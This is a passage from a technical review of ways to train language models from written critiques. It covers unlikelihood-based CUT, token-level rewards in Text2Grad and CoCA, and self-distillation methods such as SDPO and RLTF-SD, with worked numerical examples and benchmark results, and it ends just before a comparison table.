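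A higher λ gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The rule is weakest on the model's most confident mistakes, because no probability exceeds 1. With λ = 1.2, a token can't be marked if its probability under the praise is above 0.83. For example, if the model is so strongly inclined to price each pack that it gives "5.50" a probability of 0.85 even under praise, no complaint can get that token marked.

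### Lowering some words and raising the rest

The penalty comes from unlikelihood training, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves. Where ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p, unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p), which falls as a token becomes less probable. CUT's first loss uses both:

L₁ = −(1/N) [Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + Σ wₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

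The first sum runs over the unmarked tokens and the second over the marked ones. The weight wₜ is α × p(yₜ | x, j⁻, y₁…yₜ₋₁)^γ, where α and γ are constants. The judgment helps to choose and weight the marked tokens, but training changes the probabilities the model assigns without a judgment in the prompt, so users don't need to include one with their questions.

With α and γ both 1, "5.50" gets a weight of 0.6. If the model gives it a probability of 0.5 without seeing a judgment, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42. The penalty shrinks as the word becomes less likely, falling to 0.06 at a probability of 0.1. The weight also limits the harm from marking tokens whose probabilities differ only trivially. A token with probability 0.002 under the complaint and 0.001 under the praise passes the test easily, but its weight is only 0.002.

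When the penalty lowers the probability of "5.50", the probability of other tokens must rise. Suppose "4" has a probability of 0.3 and "6", which makes no sense here, has 0.2. Both become more probable, and "4" gains more because it was already more probable. Fine-tuning on a refinement would raise the probability of "4" directly, whereas with CUT the replacement depends on the probabilities the model already assigns. If the model gives "4" almost no probability, the penalty may only replace one wrong number with another. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises unlikelihood training on similar grounds, because lowering the probability of unwanted tokens can raise that of irrelevant ones.

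The unmarked words of a bad answer get ordinary fine-tuning, so training makes a fault that escapes the marking more probable.

The second loss, L₂, applies to whole answers. It raises the probability of a satisfactory answer given only the question, and of a faulty answer given the question and the complaint about that answer. Training on faulty answers in this way is hindsight relabelling, which CUT uses only for those answers. CUT minimises L₁ + L₂.

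### Which parts matter

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained LLaMA2-chat-13b, Meta's 2023 chat model with 13 billion weights. They used 1,317 triplets from the Shepherd collection for general instructions and 10,827 for summaries. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and the summary score measures overlap with a reference summary.

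| Version | TruthfulQA (%) | Summaries (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.44 | 23.44 |
| Full CUT | 52.58 | 40.12 |
| Without L₁ | 39.01 | 37.46 |
| Without satisfactory answers in L₂ | none in the data | 26.37 |
| Without faulty answers in L₂ | 47.24 | 33.92 |
| Same weight for all marked words | 48.84 | 40.05 |
| Penalty on every word of a faulty answer | failed to converge | failed to converge |

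The failure in the last row is understandable, because most words in a bad answer are harmless. The beef answer needs "5", "×" and "=", and so do good answers to similar questions. Shepherd also contains no answers that count as satisfactory, so nothing in that run trained the model to write any particular text in reply to a bare question. The lack of good answers can't be the whole explanation, since the run on the summary data also failed, and that data did contain good answers.

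Removing L₁ lowered the TruthfulQA score to 39.01, which is well below the untrained model and exactly the same as the hindsight baseline. On Shepherd, the remaining loss is hindsight relabelling. The summarisation score of 37.46 also equals the hindsight baseline's, although the two losses should treat good answers slightly differently in that task. Perhaps both sets of figures came from the same runs.

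Xu and colleagues conclude that the unlikelihood penalty plays a crucial part in reducing false statements. Their ablation doesn't quite establish this, because removing L₁ removes the training on unmarked words as well as the penalty on marked ones. A cleaner test would keep the training on unmarked words and ignore the marked ones. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from penalising faulty words and how much from not imitating them.

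Contrasting the two judgments mattered much less for summaries. The version without L₁ still achieved about 84% of the full improvement, while leaving the satisfactory answers out of L₂ removed most of that improvement. The model apparently learned to summarise mainly by imitating good summaries.

### Stronger models and repeated rounds

The next table shows the results of offline training on Shepherd for several chat models. AlpacaEval is the percentage of a model's answers that GPT-4 rates above those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

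| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.40 | 86.94 | 43.71 | 51.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.09 | 90.73 | 45.44 | 52.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.70 | 93.04 | 53.09 | 55.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.33 | 82.75 | 55.54 | 57.61 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.51 | 81.96 | 30.35 | 30.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.79 | 94.09 | 51.65 | 51.82 |

The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 15.5 points to 0.3 as the starting score rises. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so Llama 3's 0.3-point gain amounts to two or three answers. The gain must be small partly because a model that already wins 94% of comparisons has little room to improve. But Llama 3 had plenty of room on TruthfulQA and gained only 0.17 points there.

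A more likely explanation is that the Shepherd judgments describe other models' answers, and a better model no longer makes many of those mistakes. It may even learn to write worse answers from the unmarked words, which weaker models wrote. However, a stronger model should be better at connecting a complaint with the words that caused it. The results give little reason to expect large gains from applying the offline recipe to current models, which are far stronger than Llama 3 8B. They don't show whether such models would benefit from fresh judgments of their own answers.

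Xu and colleagues tried fresh judgments only on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each of five rounds, the model answered 1,000 instructions, GPT-4 either replied "perfect" or listed the mistakes, and the researchers used CUT to train the model on the answers and judgments. GPT-4 approved 713 of 1,000 answers from the original model. Training on too many approved answers hurt performance, so the researchers discarded most of them.

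The AlpacaEval score rose from 81.09 to 89.75 in the first round, then to 90.23, 91.04 and 91.68, and fell to 90.68 in the fifth. After the first round, online training was slightly behind offline training on both AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, although Xu and colleagues write that it was ahead. It did not overtake offline training on both until round three, when it had used 3,000 judgments, compared with 1,317 for offline training.

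The paper offers two possible explanations for the fall in round five. GPT-4's judgments may have been too inaccurate for the improved model, or the model may have lacked knowledge that judgments couldn't supply. Both are plausible, but the one-point fall is also about the size of the standard error on a single AlpacaEval score, and TruthfulQA reached its highest value, 52.96, in the same round. It is safer to say that progress had nearly stopped than that the model had begun to get worse. Some of the earlier rise may also reflect GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 both wrote the judgments and scored AlpacaEval.

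### Turning a judgment into scores for phrases

CUT infers the faulty words from a shift in probabilities. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach and has the judge quote them. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and then copies out the phrases that are good or poor according to the critique. Each token in a good phrase scores +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and all others 0. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learned to write both the critique and the list of phrases so that it could replace GPT-4o during training.

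Reinforcement learning with PPO then uses the scores. In its simplest form, the update follows

Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where δₜ is the token's score and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more probable. A score of −1 reverses that direction. PPO also passes some of the blame back to earlier tokens. With the typical discount of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places before a poor phrase receives about 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of its penalty, before PPO subtracts what it expected at that point.

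The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on one score per answer, and with a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining itself.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% of problems solved) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without explanations | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

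Without explanations, Text2Grad did worse than PPO on code and open-ended questions. The critique seems to help by making the choice of phrases more accurate, even though the policy is never trained on its words. Labelling more tokens didn't help. When the judge scored them individually and labelled about 70%, the summary score was only 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to labels on verbs and function words that had little to do with quality.

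Despite these gains, the Llama judge was poor at finding faults in answers to the open-ended questions. It found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had put in poor phrases, and only 46% of the tokens it marked agreed with GPT-4o. For code, the figures were 71% and 84%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a fault matters less than marking a good phrase as faulty, because a missed fault scores 0 and training leaves it alone. This is an advantage over CUT, which would make the missed faulty words more likely. Text2Grad also has the advantage that it can use praise, while CUT works poorly with judgments that mostly commend an answer.

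The conversion preserves the location of a fault and whether the judge approved of the phrase, but loses the reason, the severity and any suggested correction. In one example, a program had to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The judge wrote that the program "fails to check" both orders, but the policy received only −1 for each token of an existing loop. This removed the hint about what to write instead, much as a −1 on "5.50" would omit "multiply by the pounds".

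When a judge gives only a verdict, *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses the judge's gradients to estimate how much each word of the answer contributed to it. The method works backwards from the token in which the judge states its decision, then divides the verdict's reward among the words according to these estimates. It needs access to the judge's weights, so it cannot be used with human judges or most commercial models.

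### Separating the verdict from the location

CUT uses one comparison both to locate a word and to judge it faulty. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. A judge checks several answers to the same question against a list of criteria. An answer's result on a criterion, relative to the other answers, determines the sign and size of the credit. The model then processes the answer with and without that criterion in its prompt, and most of the credit goes to the positions where its predictions change most, in either direction.

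This raised an 8-billion-weight model's average on seven medical and scientific benchmarks to 64.5%, compared with 60.3% when every token received equal credit. Moving the credit to random positions gave 53.1%, below the 55.3% the model started with. In a separate check, predictions shifted more on the relevant words than on the rest in 988 of 1,000 answer-criterion pairs. The difference was often modest, though, and the shift was at least twice as large in only 47% of the medical pairs.

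When Zhu and colleagues instead favoured words whose probability rose, which is closer to CUT's rule, the average fell to 54.2%. This is not quite a test of CUT, because the prompts differ. Their prompt tells the model to satisfy the criterion, so the words that become more probable in a failed answer are likely to be those that comply, and these words get the blame. CUT's prompt describes the fault, so the words that become more probable should be the faulty ones.

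### Missing words and innocent-looking steps

When an answer leaves something out, none of these methods has an obvious word to penalise, and omissions are common. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators found that 75% of the answers were missing information. They marked other errors on particular passages but recorded missing information for the answer as a whole.

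When a critique points out an omission, Text2Grad penalises words that are present. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique says that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked "poor" are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", though the critique doesn't call either false. The annotation prompt allows this because it counts a phrase as poor if more important content could replace it. That is reasonable for a summary, where space is limited, but in medical advice, penalising a true sentence because a warning is missing could remove the sentence without adding the warning.

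An omission can still be located at the point where the missing words should have gone. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predictions for the same answer with and without one constraint in the prompt, much as CoCA does with criteria. When an answer lacked required quotation marks, the predictions shifted at its first token. The signal was weaker than for constraints the answer had met. For Qwen2.5-7B, the relevant part of the text made up about a tenth of the tokens in each case, but it accounted for 27.6% of the total shift when the answer met the constraint and 17.7% when it didn't.

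CUT could in principle use the same signal by marking the token that ends an answer too early. The penalty would make the model more likely to keep writing, but the model would not learn from it what to add. Omissions can also persist across the online rounds. In one example, the original Llama 2 invented a file name when asked what a short LaTeX file produces. After round one, the answer no longer included the invented name, but it left out the document's second sentence, which stayed missing until round four.

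CUT can also miss a wrong early step. Suppose a program sorts a long list again on every pass through a loop, and the judgment is that it runs too slowly. The mistake is the decision to sort inside the loop. To mark that line, the model must predict, on reaching it, that sorting there will lead to the complaint. Otherwise, the line is about equally probable under the complaint and the praise. The later lines carry out the plan correctly, so they don't stand out either. CUT may then mark nothing and train the model to write the slow program.

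PPO spreads blame backward from a failure, which helps a little, but the blame weakens with distance and falls on faulty and sound tokens alike. A judge that has read the whole attempt can do better by identifying the step at fault. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks by having the judge cite the steps behind each of its ratings and concentrating the credit or blame on those steps. An early step can take most of the blame for a late failure, provided that the judge traces the failure back to it. But every step keeps the sign of the overall result, so a good step in a failed attempt can avoid blame but can't earn credit.

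## Self-distillation: matching the model that has read the judgment

A model that reads a judgment of its answer usually does better on the next try. Self-distillation trains the model to do as well without the judgment. The same network is both the self-teacher, which is given the judgment, and the student, which is given only the question. The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher, though a stronger model may write the judgments.

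The student can learn from the self-teacher in two ways. In rewriting, the self-teacher produces a new answer, and the student learns to give that answer from the question alone. In rescoring, the self-teacher computes new probabilities at every token of the old answer, and the student learns to match them. Hübotter and colleagues introduced rescoring in January 2026 as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Song and colleagues followed in February with a rewriting method, RLTF-SD (reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation).

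### Rewriting the answer

RLTF-SD starts with several answers to the same question and a judgment of each. The model then reads the question, its answer y and the judgment j, and writes a revised answer y′. Training maximises

E[(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′)) × A(y′)]

where A(y′) is the reward for the revised answer minus a baseline, and π_ref is a fixed probability still to be chosen. The judgment influences which answers appear in the average, but training changes only the probability of giving them without it.

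π_ref could be the probability that the self-teacher assigned to the revised answer. This is importance sampling, as in the derivation of ILF, and it makes the objective equal on average to J(π), the reward on first answers. But an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable without the judgment, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, and if each is 5% more probable, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000 and that one answer dominates the batch.

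Clipping the weights to a narrow range removes the extremes but adds some bias. Song and colleagues go further and set π_ref to the student's own current probability, held fixed. The ratio is then 1, and the update becomes

E[A(y′) ∇ log π(y′ | x)]

The simpler update no longer points exactly in the direction that raises J(π). Suppose the model finds the $110 solution once in a thousand attempts by itself and half the time after reading the complaint about the weight. Full importance weighting would give each solution found after reading the complaint a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, while the simpler update gives it a weight of 1. This bias favours answers that the model can give only with help, which are more or less the answers the method is meant to teach.

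### Why the baseline comes from the first attempts

GRPO would compare each revised answer with the average of the revised answers. That fails when the judgments work well. If a revision is right with probability p, all N revisions in a group get the same score with probability

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

and then every advantage is zero. With p = 0.95 and N = 8, this comes to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about 66% of groups give no update. The student may still get most of its first answers wrong, but it learns almost nothing from a self-teacher that is nearly always right.

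Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead. If two of eight first attempts were right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. This signal shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

This baseline would leave the average update unchanged if full importance weights were used, but without them it also affects what the model learns. The average advantage in a group is the success rate after the judgment minus the success rate before it. The student therefore imitates the revisions more strongly the more the judgments raised the success rate, and on average moves away from them if the judgments lowered it.

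RLTF-SD is in effect pseudo-improvement with a baseline. If A were 1 for a right rewrite and 0 for a wrong one, the update would match ILF, which fine-tunes on rewrites that pass the test. The baseline adds a penalty for failed rewrites. If two of eight first attempts are right, the baseline is 0.25, so a rewrite that ends in $100 gets −0.25. If every first attempt is wrong, the baseline is zero, failed rewrites get no penalty, and the two methods make the same update.

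Song and colleagues tested these choices on MATH-500 and on logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves. Importance weighting made training unstable even with clipping. Among the versions without it, the first-attempt baseline did best, then the second-attempt baseline, then fine-tuning on correct revisions alone. The full method, which adds this objective to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, beat reward-only training on every benchmark they tried. The method still needs a reward for every revision, so the written judgments only supplement the score.

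### Rescoring the old answer

SDPO doesn't generate a second answer. The self-teacher reads the old answer token by token and computes, at each point, what it would have written next. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, j, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Each update holds the self-teacher's side fixed. Otherwise the network could reduce the mismatch by learning to ignore the judgment.

Hübotter and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which every possible next token v has its own advantage:

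Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x, j, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Suppose that after "5 ×" in the beef answer, the student gives "5.50" a probability of 0.6, and the self-teacher, having read that the answer omits the weight, gives it 0.1. The advantage is log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.79. If the student gives "4" a probability of 0.3 and the self-teacher gives it 0.8, its advantage is about +0.98. At the next position, both give an equals sign a similarly high probability, so its advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give all these tokens the same advantage.

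The self-teacher is p(y | x, j), the same conditional distribution that hindsight relabelling trains, but SDPO's prompt presents the complaint as feedback on an unsuccessful earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution. The complaint should therefore make "5.50" less probable, whereas in hindsight relabelling and CUT it makes "5.50" more probable. SDPO doesn't directly train the model to read complaints this way, but relies on the model already being able to do so.

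### What SDPO achieved, and what its teacher saw

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 recent contest programming problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score came from all of them. Training and scoring apparently used the same problems, so the result measures improvement on problems the model had practised.

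SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the model. It was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model. Presumably a weak model can't work out from an error message which of its choices to change. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, but slightly hurt the one with 8 billion.

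Finding the faulty tokens accounts for only part of SDPO's gain over GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, and the method still beat GRPO.

The 48.8% also comes from a setup that mixes judgments with successful solutions. The standard prompt shows the self-teacher a successful attempt at the problem if there is one, and includes the test report only if there isn't. The next table separates the two, giving accuracy in per cent for runs that stopped after 60 steps instead of 80.

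| What the self-teacher saw | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Report and solution | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Report, solution and the answer under review | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Test reports alone did no better than GRPO with right-or-wrong scores. Adding them to the solutions raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points but barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy. If the ablation used the standard prompt, the reports matter only on problems where every attempt failed, which would probably explain the difference. The self-teacher seldom solves those problems either, so its average accuracy hardly changes, but the student could learn nothing from them without a report.

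The last row shows that, surprisingly, the self-teacher did not benefit from seeing the answer that the report is about, because it tended to copy that answer. When the prompt included the original attempt, the self-teacher produced the same test output as that attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out, and the trained student became less varied in its choices.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that judgments alone can help, because the self-teacher had only error reports to use until SDPO found a solution. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of producing a correct solution in 64 attempts, and ran SDPO on each problem separately until it found one. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping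 the reports in a long conversation. SDPO took 321 attempts to solve one problem that neither alternative solved. Nine problems is a small sample, but GRPO would have had no signal on any of them before the first success.

### When the self-teacher has little to teach

If the judgment doesn't help the model, matching the self-teacher should achieve nothing. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) tested this in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*. They gave Qwen3-8B six kinds of context on LiveCodeBench, including test feedback, hints, solutions with feedback and nothing extra, and measured how much each raised its accuracy before training. This initial improvement explained 95% of the variation in how much the student gained after 50 steps of self-distillation, and an initial improvement of zero predicted almost no gain. The relationship also held across four sizes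 of Qwen3 and for Olmo-3-7B, though the Olmo fit appears to rest on only three contexts.

The gap takes little compute to measure, so it is probably worth checking before a training run, but it doesn't fully predict how well the student will perform. In Hübotter and colleagues' table, two contexts gave self-teachers nearly identical scores, 42.4% and 42.5%, but produced students 5.7 points apart. The initial self-teacher never solved most of the hard problems, yet SDPO eventually solved some of them. Apparently, a self-teacher can make the right next step more probable long before it can complete an answer.

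The reverse also happens. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) studies agents that alternate between reasoning and searching for documents. The self-teacher was often better than the student, but the student did not learn to match it. The student's outputs settled into templates that looked varied but had little to do with the question, and fewer and fewer outputs gave a usable signal.

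One fix is to train the self-teacher too. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) alternates between training the teacher to use feedback better and distilling the result into the student. Using the model's own critiques of its failed answers, this method averaged 78.1% on science questions with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.9% for SDPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 72.0% and 67.5%. The smaller model gained more, which fits the idea that reading feedback poorly holds weak models back.

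### A judgment teaches something different from a solution

In much of the literature on self-distillation, the teacher sees a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, distinguishes on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees the reference solution, from SDPO, in which it sees textual feedback. The two methods work in nearly the same way, but their training signals can be very different.

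Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured the difference directly. They collected wrong answers in which other models had marked the mistaken sentences. They compared how the self-teacher's predictions changed just after the first mistake with how they changed in sound passages earlier in the same answer. After the mistake, a useful teacher's predictions should change more than elsewhere and give the student's tokens lower probability. The table gives both measures for Qwen3-1.7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in standard deviations of the changes in sound passages.

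| What the self-teacher saw | Extra change in predictions | Extra change in the probability of the student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

With the solution in its prompt, the teacher failed on both counts. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find a mistake, the model must compare the solution with the answer until it finds where they differ. It can do this while writing a critique, but not while scoring tokens one after another.

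All the critics had seen the reference solution, so their critiques used the same information as the teacher given the solution. But GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, and its critiques reflect some of that ability, so the self-written critiques are the fairer test. Their effect was small for Qwen3-1.7B and clearer for a larger model, Olmo-3-32B. On the easier maths problems, Olmo's own critiques scored +0.54 and −0.39, compared with +0.21 and −0.09 for the solution.

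Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and explained the fault. The quotation contributed most to locating the mistake, and the explanation contributed most to correcting it. With the explanation removed, the probability of the student's tokens on the puzzles fell by 0.16 instead of 0.62. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, quoting the faulty sentence without explaining it raised that probability by 0.21.

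The critiques also made the self-teacher more likely to backtrack after a mistake. In puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became its most likely next word at 23.9% of the positions examined after a mistake, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the solution in the prompt, both figures were 4.9%. A student trained on this signal learns, in part, to notice errors it has already made. In the beef example, it would write "5 × 5.50 = $27.50" and then go back to account for the weight.

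Once an answer contains a mistake, the later steps build on it and can also be poor training material. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by combining rewriting and rescoring. The student keeps its answer up to the last error and, given the critique, rewrites the rest. A teacher that is also given the critique then scores the new part, and the student learns from those scores without the critique.

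Kara and Ersoy (2026) also compare judgments with solutions in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 difficult maths problems and tested it on 30 others. Average accuracy was 35.8% when the teacher saw a step-by-step critique, 30.6% when it saw the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. These are the best scores from any point in training, chosen using the test problems themselves, and the 5-point gap between critiques and solutions amounts to fewer than two problems.

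Their critiques were also unusual because the critic, which had the reference solution, copied every correct step word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. Its critique of the beef answer would therefore look much like a corrected solution. Kara and Ersoy found that if the critic only wrote that a step was correct, without copying it, the self-teacher tended to lower the probability of that step's tokens. Training on ordinary judgments, which rarely repeat what was good, may therefore lower the probability of sound work that the judge explicitly approved.

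### Style drift and the contrastive repair

A teacher that has seen the solution has little reason to express doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares 800 correct answers that a reasoning model wrote unaided with 800 that it wrote with the solution in its prompt. The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens, while the guided ones averaged about 2,000 and contained far fewer expressions of doubt. Fine-tuning on the guided answers teaches the model to write as if the solution were in its prompt even when it isn't, and suppresses the doubts that help it explore and catch its own errors.

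In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in rescoring. On maths answers, putting a solution in the prompt changed the log-probability of stylistic tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by 0.263 on average, but that of numbers and mathematical symbols by only 0.083, so most of the training signal was about style. In their experiments, SDPO with reference solutions lowered the average maths scores of all three Qwen3 models by 0.3 to 3.0 points, while GRPO raised all three.

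Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter answers as a benefit. On science questions, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and usually more accurate. In one example, GRPO's answer ran to 5,549 tokens, repeated its reasoning and used "Wait" 25 times, while SDPO's was correct in 764 tokens. The teacher in these experiments had also seen correct solutions. Cutting repetition probably helps on undergraduate multiple-choice questions but lowers accuracy on competition problems, where a model needs to recheck its reasoning. Judgments may avoid this problem, since critiques made "Wait" more likely in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiments, but those training runs lasted only 100 steps.

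Pan and colleagues' repair is to subtract the effect of a wrong solution from the effect of a right one. The teacher scores each token twice, with the same prompt wording, and the signal becomes

log π(yₜ | x, right solution, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, wrong solution, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If seeing either solution cuts the probability of "Wait" from 0.2 to 0.05, the two effects cancel and the word gets no penalty. If "5.50" has a probability of 0.1 after the right solution and 0.7 after one that also forgets the weight, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ −1.95. The method averages over several wrong solutions because a single one may contain an unrelated mistake. The result can strengthen or weaken GRPO's advantage for a token but cannot reverse its sign.

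This beat GRPO on average for all four models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points on maths and 3.3 to 7.4 on logic puzzles. But the contrast needs both a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, so the method discards groups that have only one kind. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always fails, where a judgment would be most useful. *I-SDPO* (2026) instead applies self-distillation only to groups in which every attempt failed, and GRPO to the rest. It used the self-teacher less than SDPO alone but reached higher final accuracy on science questions.

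For written judgments, *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a similar comparison. It holds the question and answer fixed and changes only the feedback, so that the teacher's existing preferences cancel out. If the feedback doesn't change the teacher's predictions, the student gets no training signal.

Another option is to show the teacher less. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced full solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, a way of looking at the problem or only its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a model with 4 billion weights and by 1.6 for one with 8 billion. Even the final answer alone came within 0.2 points of the solution. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, did best with the full solution. The hints aren't judgments, because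 they came from solutions and took no account of the student's answer, but the results suggest that the teacher needs direction more than detail.

### A better teacher can still make the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, criticize SDPO's loss, whereas the earlier criticisms concern what the teacher sees. They prove that a step towards a better teacher under SDPO's KL divergence can lower the student's reward.

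For example, suppose three possible answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average reward of 0.40. The self-teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.01 and 0.39, for an average of 0.605. The log-ratio advantages are +1.79, −4.09 and +0.26, so by far the strongest push is against the middling answer. More of the probability it loses goes to the bad answer than to the good one, because the student already gives the bad answer three times as often. After a small idealised step, the probabilities are about 0.14, 0.48 and 0.37, and the average reward has fallen to 0.386.

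In this example the damage is temporary, because repeating the step would eventually make the student match the teacher. A real student may never match its teacher exactly, and the teacher may change in the meantime.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that SDPO compares student and teacher at each token while taking the earlier tokens as given. If an early decision causes trouble only later, student and teacher disagree at the later tokens, and the update can leave the decision itself uncorrected, as with CUT. In their two-step example, this kind of update stays at an average reward of 1/3, while one that accounts for later consequences reaches 2/5.

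Their alternative builds on DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations that the learner gets itself into. The new loss at each token is

−Σᵥ π(v | x, j, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of by the log-ratio. In the example, an equally small step moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher and raises the reward to about 0.42. A second term passes later disagreements back to the earlier tokens that led to them. The loss can also work from samples of the teacher's choices, so the teacher could be a person or a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

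On LiveCodeBench, where the feedback came from running the code, the new method scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. On science questions, where the teacher saw correct solutions, it beat SDPO by about 3 points with both models tested. The theoretical flaw is real, but fixing it raised the LiveCodeBench score much less than moving from GRPO to SDPO did.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can weaken a model's existing abilities. Hübotter and colleagues tested for this after the programming runs by measuring instruction following, writing and general knowledge. The average score fell slightly with all three methods, from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers. The fine-tuned model also learned less, reaching 42.7% on the programming problems, while SDPO improved the most.

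Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, ran 1,200 training runs to find out which design choices matter. Their teacher saw a full reference answer, and only a side experiment used feedback on the student's answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers usually taught the new task best, but when it did, scores on general benchmarks fell by 3 to 21 points. With most versions of self-distillation, the model learned somewhat less but also forgot less for the amount it learned.

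How quickly the self-teacher's weights follow the student's had the largest effect of any choice. A moving teacher can improve along with the student, but it also picks up the student's errors and feeds them back. As the teacher followed the student faster, accuracy on the new task rose and then fell, sometimes below where it was before training. The speed at which accuracy peaked depended on the task and the model. This fits the results for SDPO, where a teacher identical to the current student peaked at 36.1% before training diverged, a frozen one reached 48.8%, and slowly moving ones reached 49.3% and 50.6%. It may also explain why some researchers recommend a moving teacher and others a frozen one.

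Zuin and colleagues also compared training on text the student writes, as in rescoring, with training on text the teacher writes, as in rewriting. The choice made little difference on ordinary tasks. On tasks that contradicted the model's habits, such as arithmetic in base 9, the teacher's text added a median of 8 points and caused almost no extra forgetting. A student that always calculates in base 10 rarely writes text where a correction could move it toward base 9, so the teacher has to write the first examples.

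## What direct comparisons show

Most experiments described so far compare one way of using judgments with ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A few compare several of the methods on the same data, but the best method differs from one experiment to the next. Much of this variation comes from the data and the version of each method the researchers used.

### Five methods and 1,317 judgments

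To test CUT, Xu and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on the 1,317 Shepherd triplets and the 10,827 triplets about summaries, starting from both the base model (cold start) and the chat version (warm start). In the table, ILF is fine-tuning on refinements, and ILF with DPO also pushes the model away from the original answers.

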